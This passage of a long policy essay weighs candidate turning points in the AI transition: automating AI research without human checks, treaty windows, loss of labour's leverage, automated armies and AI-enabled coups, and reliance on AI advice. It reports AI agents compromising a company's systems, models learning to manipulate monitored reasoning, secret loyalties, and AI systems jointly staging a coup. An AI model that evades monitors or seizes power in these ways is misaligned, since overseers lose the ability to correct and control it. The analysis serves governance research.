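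If takeoff is slow and many comparable systems appear around the same time, whoever controls one of them has roughly the influence of a head of government or a very rich industrialist. That is a great deal of power, but others have it too and can form alliances against anyone who goes too far.

This protection assumes that the systems obey different people. When a reader asked Kokotajlo what disaster he thought most plausible, he described many powerful AI systems staging a coup together and setting up an order they preferred. Companies that use similar training methods could easily produce systems with similar faults. In that case it would hardly matter which system came first, and nobody would control any of them.

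### When AI research runs itself

People usually treat the automation of AI research as decisive because they expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, but if r is below 1, the loop of AI improving AI slows down even when AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at improving AI by its developers' measures without getting much better at most paid work. The strong version of this candidate therefore requires a runaway loop that produces abilities that matter outside the laboratory.

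Recursive self-improvement also lacks an agreed definition. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job by itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that under the looser definition it has been happening for years, since researchers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic's chart of its own research has a top level for full autonomy, which was still at 0% in September 2026.

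In a weaker version of the candidate, a company decides to let its AI research run without human checks. This might be a turning point even if the research then improved AI quite slowly. The systems would choose the experiments, judge the results and train their successors, so a fault in one generation could pass to the next without anybody noticing.

Narayanan doubts almost every other candidate but makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 note, he predicts that even if individual tasks were completely automated, people would still do the work between them, which is hard to specify but essential. He thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety, and that people don't have to check every task as long as the process has enough points where they can oversee it. But he writes that full recursive self-improvement "is where this balance of agency can break",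 and he thinks regulators would do better to target that closed loop than the amount of computing power a company uses.

This can be reconciled with *AGI is not a milestone*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a critical point beyond which people couldn't stay in control. They were discussing capability, whereas closing the loop is a matter of power, since a company has to give its systems permission to work unsupervised. Narayanan also still doubts that the loop would lead to superintelligence. So he accepts that people could lose control of AI development without an intelligence explosion, which is more than sceptics usually concede.

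Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, says of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI adds that the decision should depend on informed democratic choices as well as on its ability to keep humans in control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, told *Fortune* that building such a loop was probably the worst idea in human history, and that the companies were doing it anyway.

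Aguirre has a point about the direction. OpenAI intends its automated researcher of 2028 to work under human supervision, but supervision can mean very little. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that as AI does more of the research, and faster, oversight has to shrink until people mostly read reports of experiments that AI systems have run. OpenAI's figures for mid-August show its agents running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. (*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) calls this research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.) If the entire research staff did nothing but check the agents, each hour of agent work would get about 19 minutes of human attention, or less than two minutes if there were ten times as many agents.

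People were still deeply involved at that stage, setting research priorities and deciding which systems to scale up or deploy. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes had needed at least one human intervention. But interventions take time, and every company in a race has a reason to cut them. A company might never explicitly decide to close the loop. It might just drop one check after another because the last hundred found nothing, which would be drift or layering in Streeck and Thelen's sense. A rule that named particular checks in advance would at least make it obvious when somebody removed one.

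For now, companies can still reverse such steps. After its agents compromised its systems in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra models, whose share of the computing power in this kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the spare chips to train other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the company slowed work on one dangerous system while doing almost as much training in total.

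Reversing course could be much harder after ten years. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less as models learn to manipulate that reasoning and get smarter without writing it out. A slow takeoff would give people more time to invent better methods and more chances to restore the checks. But they would still need to understand the research well enough to know what to check, and it isn't clear that anyone would after AI systems had spent a decade designing one another.

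## Candidate turning points that survive gradual change

A company can drop its human checks on AI research one at a time, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Five other candidate turning points don't require a jump either, and they don't require one actor to hold a lasting lead. The remaining two of the four questions are harder to answer for these candidates: whether people could undo the result ten years later, and whether anyone identifiable makes the decision.

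### Windows for international agreement

Countries can agree on limits for a technology more easily while few of them have it. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly. That June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan at the United Nations. It drew on an earlier American report that, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposed giving an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union replied with its own proposal within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

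The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* says that the window for international control closed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was overdetermined, because American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. If that's right, 1946 wasn't a critical juncture, because no choice the negotiators were likely to make would have changed the outcome. Some cooperation was still possible after 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed, and most countries later promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

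AI will probably be harder to control than atomic bombs. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that the bombs are expensive and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. Limits on training also get harder to enforce as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every nine months, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 100 in five years, even if the chips don't improve. Inspectors could miss 100 chips much more easily than 10,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that nobody could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. It suggests using verification to delay the spread of the newest abilities, so that defenders can understand them first.

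The economist Li Gan has modelled how quickly that time might run out. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two rival countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and the follower starts six months behind. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. In arbitrary units, each country gets:

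- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 1 if both race, which is also the result when one catches the other cheating in time

If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, and it stops being attractive once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme needs less time the later it starts. The time needed falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Keeping p at 32% therefore requires closer and closer monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

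| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months, after which a cheat couldn't catch up before the planned end |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |
| Computing power doubles every three months, instead of every six | 10.9 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It fails from the start |

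Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date for planning a treaty. The last row is the most interesting for gradual change. A slow takeoff gives governments more time to negotiate, but it also gives followers time to become near equals, who have the least time to respond to cheating.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands, or non-proliferation, was never feasible. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training is not a major obstacle for governments or rich organisations. They also think trying would do harm, because a society that relied on a few companies' models would be more vulnerable to a flaw in any of them.

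This is a good argument against trying to limit who has AI, but a weaker one against agreements on how people use it. Any country with a large chemical industry could make chemical weapons, yet nearly every government has joined the treaty that bans them. The treaty did not depend on keeping chemistry secret, though some governments have violated it.

The proposals of late 2026 mix limits on capability with rules of conduct. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10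 means a model predicts the next piece of text about as well as a guess among ten equally likely options. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement leaves out where to set the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants agreement in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. All four guardrails would still make sense if fifty countries had advanced AI, so this kind of agreement could remain useful as the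 technology spreads. They are also vague enough that governments could agree to them without changing much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants laws setting speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, since arms control has usually developed in stages.

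The opportunity for agreement shrinks over several years, with a few scheduled chances along the way, such as the 2027 summit. If that summit fails, governments can try again on worse terms. A failure would be permanent only if something irreversible happened before the next attempt.

### When nobody needs people's work

Employment can fall very slowly while workers' power disappears. Suppose a railway keeps 1,000 drivers under a long contract, and AI becomes able to run every train safely. Employment figures would not change, but the drivers could no longer stop the trains by refusing to work.

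Some workers' bargaining power could also rise for a while. If AI does 95% of a hospital's work and the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription, a few pharmacists could shut the hospital down. They might have more bargaining power than the whole staff had before, until AI could approve prescriptions too and the law allowed it. They would then lose that power suddenly, even without a sudden improvement in AI. But this would happen at different times in different industries, so no single date would matter much for society as a whole.

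Governments, like employers, depend on workers. Personal income taxes and social-security contributions supply roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needed these taxes with states that rely on oil revenue.

The evidence on oil is more mixed than the comparison suggests. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross thought low taxes, generous spending and well-funded security forces helped to explain this. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. A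 country might rely on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing, in which case oil isn't the cause of the bad government.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only around the end of the 1970s, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If so, who receives the money matters a great deal. A government that owned the AI industry would resemble an oil state after nationalisation, but the comparison would be much weaker if most people held shares in AI companies. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and its politicians know that cutting it is unpopular.

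The best objection to treating the loss of economic power as a turning point is that people can replace that power with votes, property and legal rights. But like the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, they would have to secure these while employers still needed their work, so the early years could matter more than later ones even if no single year was decisive. Ten years later, a government could restore much of what people had lost if voters could still force it to.

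### Soldiers and police who can't refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's commanders refused to fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. But the trade unions called a general strike and many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, so the coup collapsed within a week.

A ruler with automated security forces and government offices would need less cooperation from people. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks on governments that this could weaken. First, a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or the communities it recruits them from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated police would remove much of this check. Second, ordinary people have been able to revolt as a last resort, and AI that predicted and broke up protests would make that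 harder.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that AI systems might replace staff and obey only the head of an institution, that somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve the public, and that a small group might get exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports their view that officials or foreign adversaries could plant secret loyalties, but that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially once loyal AI has replaced their employees.

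*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes the related point that ordinary coups need many human conspirators. Suppose each conspirator has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others:

| People who must know | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 77% |

Real conspirators influence one another, and many coups succeed because most soldiers wait to see who is winning. Still, replacing ninety accomplices with software would remove many potential informers. AI would only have to be dependable enough to do what soldiers, police and officials now do, which requires far less than superintelligence.

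*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outsiders could also exploit an automated army, since a successful cyberattack might let them take command of it rather than just disable it. The people who built the army's systems might also take command, or a leader already in office might use the systems to escape legal limits on power, which political scientists call a self-coup.

The best objection to treating automated forces as a turning point is that automation could also make coups harder. Engineers might design military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and a system that did so reliably would be a better safeguard than conscripts who might obey out of fear. This safeguard requires someone to define an unlawful order, outsiders to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and nobody to change the rules later with a software update. These conditions could be met, but a country that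 automates before meeting them will go through a dangerous period until it does.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. The paper suggests that each country might want to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces, even though human control could slow those forces. The idea is appealing because it gives enemies a shared interest, but human control would be hard to verify, since a drone that needs a person's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't.

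Armies will probably automate through hundreds of purchases, so the shift will have no obvious date. A law on who may command automated forces would have a clear date, and so would a coup. If a coup succeeded using automated forces, its opponents could no longer rely on soldiers changing sides, and perhaps not on a general strike either. The coup might be harder to reverse after ten years, because the new rulers could use that time to automate whatever still depended on people. Of the candidate turning points that don't need a fast takeoff, such a coup could most plausibly produce lock-in.

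### Government by advice nobody can check

Forethought distinguishes three roles for AI. A tool is something a person picks up for a purpose, an agent works independently towards a goal, and infrastructure operates in the background while people build other things on top of it. Forethought expects that AI could become infrastructure for finding information and making decisions before anything like superintelligence exists. A minister might then read briefings that AI had written from evidence AI had selected, without ever deciding to defer to AI.

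The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software shows how hard it can be to challenge a system that an institution trusts. Introduced in 1999, Horizon reported shortfalls that often didn't exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and defendants had little access to such evidence. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because replacing it had proved slow and expensive. Horizon was ordinary software with no intelligence, so institutions could easily become as dependent on AI well before it surpasses human experts.

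Relying on AI advice can also weaken the skills needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes might explain part of the fall, and it covered only one medical task. But it suggests that skills can begin to decline within months.

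Returning to work without AI might get harder for a government office over time. Suppose 100 officials know how to do the work without AI, 8% of them leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. Once the office decides to go back, nobody else leaves, and each remaining expert can train one newcomer every two years.

| Years of reliance | Experts left | Years needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
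| 10 | 43 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.2 |

So waiting makes reversal steadily slower, but there is no date after which it becomes impossible. The real process could be easier, since AI could help to teach the old skills, or much harder, if universities had closed the courses and independent statistical offices had lost their funding. The remaining experts need those rival institutions for a second opinion.

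Sceptics can fairly say that people have always let some skills disappear. Most tax offices would not work better if their clerks did long division by hand. Losing a skill is harmless when the machine's answer is easy to check. It is more serious when AI advises on a war or a budget, because nobody can find out what different advice would have led to. Governments have also abandoned many expensive computer systems after scandals, and would probably abandon bad AI advisers too if the failures were visible.

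Reliance on AI judgement therefore grows gradually, with no clear decision-maker. By itself, it would usually still be reversible after ten years. It could become permanent if officials also depended on AI to evaluate the advice, or if the people who benefited from the reliance controlled the alternatives.

### The first laws about AI

Early laws have clear dates and identifiable authors. They can last because people make investments that depend on them and then defend the laws. In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, the US Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post. Social media companies later built their businesses around this protection, and almost thirty years after passing it, Congress had made only one major new exception, for sex trafficking in 2018.

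An early law can have lasting effects even if it later changes. American copyright began in 1790 with a term of 14 years that authors could renew once. It now usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The people who profited from copyright had strong reasons to ask for longer terms, while each reader lost very little from them. A law that decided who owns the work of AI systems could create a similar group of beneficiaries, and so could one that made users, rather than developers, pay for the harm AI causes.

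*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that leading companies could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use their temporary influence to write regulations that keep them in front. Companies are already helping to shape the first American rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of a September meeting between President Trump and technology leaders: press ahead, sound optimistic and police yourselves. Amodei proposes stricter legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. These requirements might make AI much safer, but Anthropic could find them easier to meet than a small rival would, so legislators shouldn't leave the details to the leading companies.

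The best objection is that a legislature can repeal whatever it passes. Congress could end the protection for websites next year if enough members wanted to. Most early AI laws would therefore constrain later policy without locking it in, and the first version of a law might matter less than how courts later interpret it.

Legal standing for AI systems could be harder to reverse, because the law would create new owners whose wealth could grow very quickly. Suppose a country lets AI systems own property, and they start with 0.1% of its wealth. If they earn 20% a year on it and spend almost nothing, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%, they will own half of the country's wealth after about 45 years. Nothing dramatic happens in any one year, but repealing the law in year 5 would affect about 0.2% of the country's wealth, while repealing it in year 45 would mean taking half, from owners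 who could hire lawyers, lobbyists and perhaps security forces.

(This doesn't settle whether AI systems deserve rights. If they can suffer, denying them any legal protection might also be a terrible early mistake. A law could protect them from cruelty without letting them accumulate unlimited property.)

### How the candidates compare

The gradual candidates affect one another, and automated military and police forces affect all the rest. While governments still have to obey elections, voters can restore workers' rights, rebuild a civil service or repeal a property law. If a small group no longer needs the agreement of soldiers or police, such changes may become irreversible. The order of the changes therefore matters as well as their speed. A country that automates its offices first, and keeps accountable people in charge of its weapons, has a better chance of correcting its mistakes than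 one that does the opposite.

| Candidate | Does it need fast takeoff? | Does it have a date? | Could people undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared arrival of AGI | Yes, for the date to matter much | Yes, though people would dispute it | Yes | Weak, apart from legal effects and what people do because they believe it |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Usually for a company, perhaps not for a major power | When the holder uses it | Probably not | Strong in a fast takeoff, much weaker in a slow one |
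| Command of the first superintelligence | Yes | Roughly | Probably not | Fails if others soon have comparable systems |
| Automated AI research with a runaway loop | Yes, it would cause one | Roughly | Probably not | Decisive if the loop runs away and its products matter outside the laboratory |
| Automated AI research without human checks | No | Only if the company decides openly | Yes at first, less easily each year | Survives as a slow slide |
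| Window for international agreement | No | Several dated chances | Governments could try again on worse terms | Survives as a series of critical junctures |
| End of the need for human labour | No | No single date | Yes, while people keep political power | Survives as a slow slide with thresholds in each industry |
| Automated armies and police | No | Laws and coups do, the slide doesn't | Probably not after a seizure of power | The strongest candidate under gradual change |
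| Reliance on AI judgement | No | No | Usually, at a growing cost | Weak alone, dangerous if independent checks disappear |
| Founding rules for AI | No | Yes | Usually, against resistance | Survives as a critical juncture, with property rights for AI the likeliest route to lock-in |

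## What the disagreement changes in practice

Suppose a donor has $1 million and wants the AI transition to go well. If one short period will settle the outcome, the donor should probably spend the money before that period ends, on work that could influence the few companies and officials who will make the decisions. If there is no such period, it makes more sense to invest most of the money, watch how AI changes society, and fund solutions to problems as they appear over several decades. A graduate choosing a career faces a similar choice, as does a government deciding whether to write an emergency plan or reform its courts.

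### The most influential time in history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He gave almost no argument for this.

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) turned Parfit's remark into a claim that could help the donor. MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them. By this definition, someone can live at a pivotal moment and have very little influence. MacAskill's example is a hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of human history but had no way of knowing it.

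Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Spending it now would do more good only if the present were an exceptionally influential time, which MacAskill doubts. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, and we treat ourselves as a random sample of them, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. With a trillion trillion people, it is one in a million trillion.

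Raising one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A clinical trial with a barely significant result gives a factor of about three, so the donor would need the equivalent of fifteen independent trials that all agreed. The arguments about superintelligence are informal, and MacAskill thinks people easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Li Si is an awkward example, since Qin did unify China in 221 BC. The dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, but emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912.)

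MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Our successors will probably know more than we do, so by the same argument we should leave money to them.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast has to be brief. People are also more likely to discover a critical technology while they are inventing things quickly. But he thinks this makes the next few thousand years unusual, not the next few decades in particular.

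Toby Ord objected to the starting odds when MacAskill published an early draft. Ord prefers a rule that gives something that hasn't happened in n periods a chance of roughly 1 in n of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century would be 1 in 2,000. But Ord would rather count lives than years, and he estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on a more cautious version of the rule.

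MacAskill replied that, by this rule, the first person ever born would have had even odds of being the strongest person of all time. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only to events such as extinction or lock-in, which prevent later ones. This is a good answer, but the rule gives only the chance of a decisive event, and the donor also needs to know whether anyone can change how that event turns out.

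Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, found a different problem with MacAskill's version of the claim, which assumes that a vast number of people will live after us. If we knew that this version was true, we would also know that humanity wasn't about to die out, and nobody would need to worry about extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what Parfit meant.

The odds are much higher if humanity might end early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people still to live, so the overall chance is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. That is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 8,600, which is still a lot, but nine agreeing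 trials would provide it.

Mogensen also doubts that there is a clear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment, but seems to count spreading better values as spending. Even if direct spending has become more effective over the centuries, investing may have improved just as much. If so, the trend is no reason for the donor to wait.

MacAskill has since moved much closer to Parfit. In February 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had really changed his view of when AI would arrive. The interview summary, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, reports that he now thinks humanity is entering one of its most critical periods. This is weaker than the claim he had argued against, because a period can be critical without the people living in it being among the million most influential ever.

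The donor may not need to settle any of this. Savings are useful only if somebody can still spend them well later. At a 5% return, the average gain from waiting a year disappears if there is about a 4.8% chance that the savings become useless in that time, for instance because AI has taken over. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. If it were 10%, $100 saved for a year would be worth $94.50 on average (105 × 0.9). A donor who believed that figure should spend soon, even if the present were no more influential than any other time, provided there was something useful to buy.

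### Large changes and small levers

Even an immense transition can leave individuals with little useful to do. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, Garfinkel (2018) asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the Industrial Revolution turn out better for us. It is hard to think of much. People have leverage only when more than one outcome is possible and the effects will last in a way they can foresee. Garfinkel found few choices whose effects had lasted even for centuries, apart from those that shaped major religions, and didn't expect irreversible decisions about AI any time soon.

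In 1787 the Englishman did have one good option, joining a new London committee that campaigned against the slave trade, which Parliament banned twenty years later. The campaign changed what a rapidly industrialising country allowed, though not how anyone built steam engines. The equivalent for AI might be work on property rights or on who commands automated police, where people can tell a good result from a bad one without predicting the technology in detail.

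Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about working on AI safety and governance. He didn't think any other way of improving the distant future was certain to succeed either, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind. Far more people do now, which weakens that part of his case.

The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical of early work on AI risk in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to address it. He compared starting early with asking people in the year 1000 to set up a field to study nuclear war.

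Hanson allowed for an exception if AI arrives suddenly and in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards. People would then have to act beforehand, and since they can't predict the date, they would have to start early. He thought many people overestimated the chance of this. He also noticed that, as they moved away from the scenario, they rarely gave another reason for starting early.

Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that now looks too long. He reasoned that people should build up a field shortly before they need it, and even Erdil's median date for full automation is only about fourteen years away, which isn't long to train researchers and pass laws. Hanson also saw no other reason to start early, but the gradual accounts provide one. Workers' bargaining power and the chance of an international agreement may both shrink with time, even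 without an explosion.

### What each side would do

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) complains that almost every AI safety discussion he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. He is partly right when it comes to choosing policies, because some measures are worth having whether or not an explosion is coming, though the value of others depends almost entirely on whether it is.

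People who expect a decisive moment tend to favour pauses, limits on capability and very tight security at the leading companies. Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience central instead, because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever any one company does. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

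| Measure | If one short period decides | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or limit on capability | Could give safety methods time to catch up | Delays benefits, and followers use the time to draw level |
| Tight security at leading companies | Stops a thief from defeating a slowdown | Prevents some crime, but matters less as methods spread |
| Faster drug trials and better courts | Mostly arrive too late | Among the most useful things a government can do |
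| Outside measurement of automated AI research | Gives warning | Shows institutions how long they have |
| Replacing weak encryption and practising recovery from attacks | Closes an easy route to power | Limits the damage from each attack |
| Rules on who commands automated forces | Make a sudden seizure of power harder | Keep later mistakes reversible |

Measuring AI research, repairing encryption and setting rules for automated forces are useful under either view, so governments could begin all three without deciding which view is right. Security at the leading companies also helps either way, though it matters much more if a decisive moment is close.

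A pause is the hardest measure for both sides to agree on, and its timing matters even to people who want one. Erdil told Patel that it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. In Gan's example, an agreement to pause held for less than nineteen months. If real agreements are that fragile, pausing in 2027 would be a mistake if the dangerous systems arrived in 2032, because the agreement would probably have ended by then. Waiting until 2032 would be a much worse mistake if the systems arrived in 2027.

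One compromise is to invest now in the ability to act later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy for the United States that takes this approach because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The government would develop ways to see what the most advanced systems can do and where the computing power is, build technology for verifying agreements it hasn't yet made, and write "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A verification system costs money even if no treaty follows, but it takes more than a month to develop, so work has to start before negotiators need it.

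### How likely does a decisive moment have to be?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that effort focused on one short period does 10 units of good if that period turns out to be decisive and 1 unit if it doesn't. Effort spread across many years and institutions does 3 units either way. If p is the probability that the period is decisive, focused effort is worth

10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

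on average. This is more than 3 when p is above 2/9, or about 22%. The threshold moves a lot when the payoffs change:

| Change to the example | Focus wins when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Focused effort yields 30 in a decisive period | 7% |
| Focused effort yields only 5 in a decisive period | 50% |
| Focused effort does 2 units of harm if the period isn't decisive | 42% |
| Spread effort yields 5 | 44% |
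| Spread effort yields only 1 if the period is decisive | 18% |

Erdil's estimate of around 20% for an explosion before 2029 is just under the original threshold, and Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% is well above it. But an explosion wouldn't necessarily settle the outcome. If only half of explosions would, 20% becomes 10% and 50% becomes 25%, which leaves Kokotajlo's estimate barely above the threshold. Someone who thinks focused work could do 30 units of good should choose it under either estimate. So people who argue only about p may be neglecting the more important question of what focused work would achieve.

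The example also makes the choice look like all or nothing, because it assumes that the thousandth person working on a problem does as much good as the first. Usually the first few do the most. Suppose instead that the good done by each kind of effort grows with the square root of the share of people working on it. The best share for focused work is then (1 + 9p)² ÷ [(1 + 9p)² + 9]:

| Probability that the period is decisive | Best share of effort to focus on it |
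|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 77% |

At 5%, focused work is a much worse choice in the all-or-nothing version, but here it should get nearly a fifth of the effort. (The 10% in the top row comes from assuming that focused work does a little good even when the period isn't decisive.) One person can't easily do a fifth of a lab security job, but a large group can assign a fifth of its members to lab security. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* similarly concludes that uncertainty about dates matters even more for a shared portfolio of work than for any one person's plans.

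This is also why sceptics should support some preparation for an outcome they think unlikely. Williams writes that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, and that the chance of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for setting aside risks that seem speculative or not immediate enough. The criticism is fair for risks that take years to prepare for, but weaker where preparation is quick or would itself be dangerous.

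### Two ways to be wrong

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and wrote several of its powers into ordinary law when it ended two years later. If a government put all advanced AI under one small committee to get through a decisive year that never came, it could do more lasting damage by making a coup easier. False alarms also erode public trust. Hanson worried in 2019 that if people kept warning about AI before it was an acute problem, the public would have learned to ignore the warnings by the time it became one.

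Ordinary procedure can do just as much harm when events move quickly. Britain's Covid inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Officials that week mostly needed to decide sooner, and building better institutions over the next decade could not have saved those people.

Rushed decisions can also be bad. MacAskill imagines a century of technological progress squeezed into a decade while people still think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would then last a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the real crisis, said that with only about 24 hours they would probably have taken much riskier actions. This is a strong reason to write emergency plans while there is still time to debate them.

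Such plans could specify which evidence would trigger them, who could use the powers, and when those powers would expire unless a legislature renewed them. MacAskill suggests a similar expiry date for the first laws on the treatment of digital beings, which could end after two decades so that people would have to start again. An expiry date is only useful if the legislature can still enforce it, so emergency powers over AI should never include command of the forces the legislature would need to do so.
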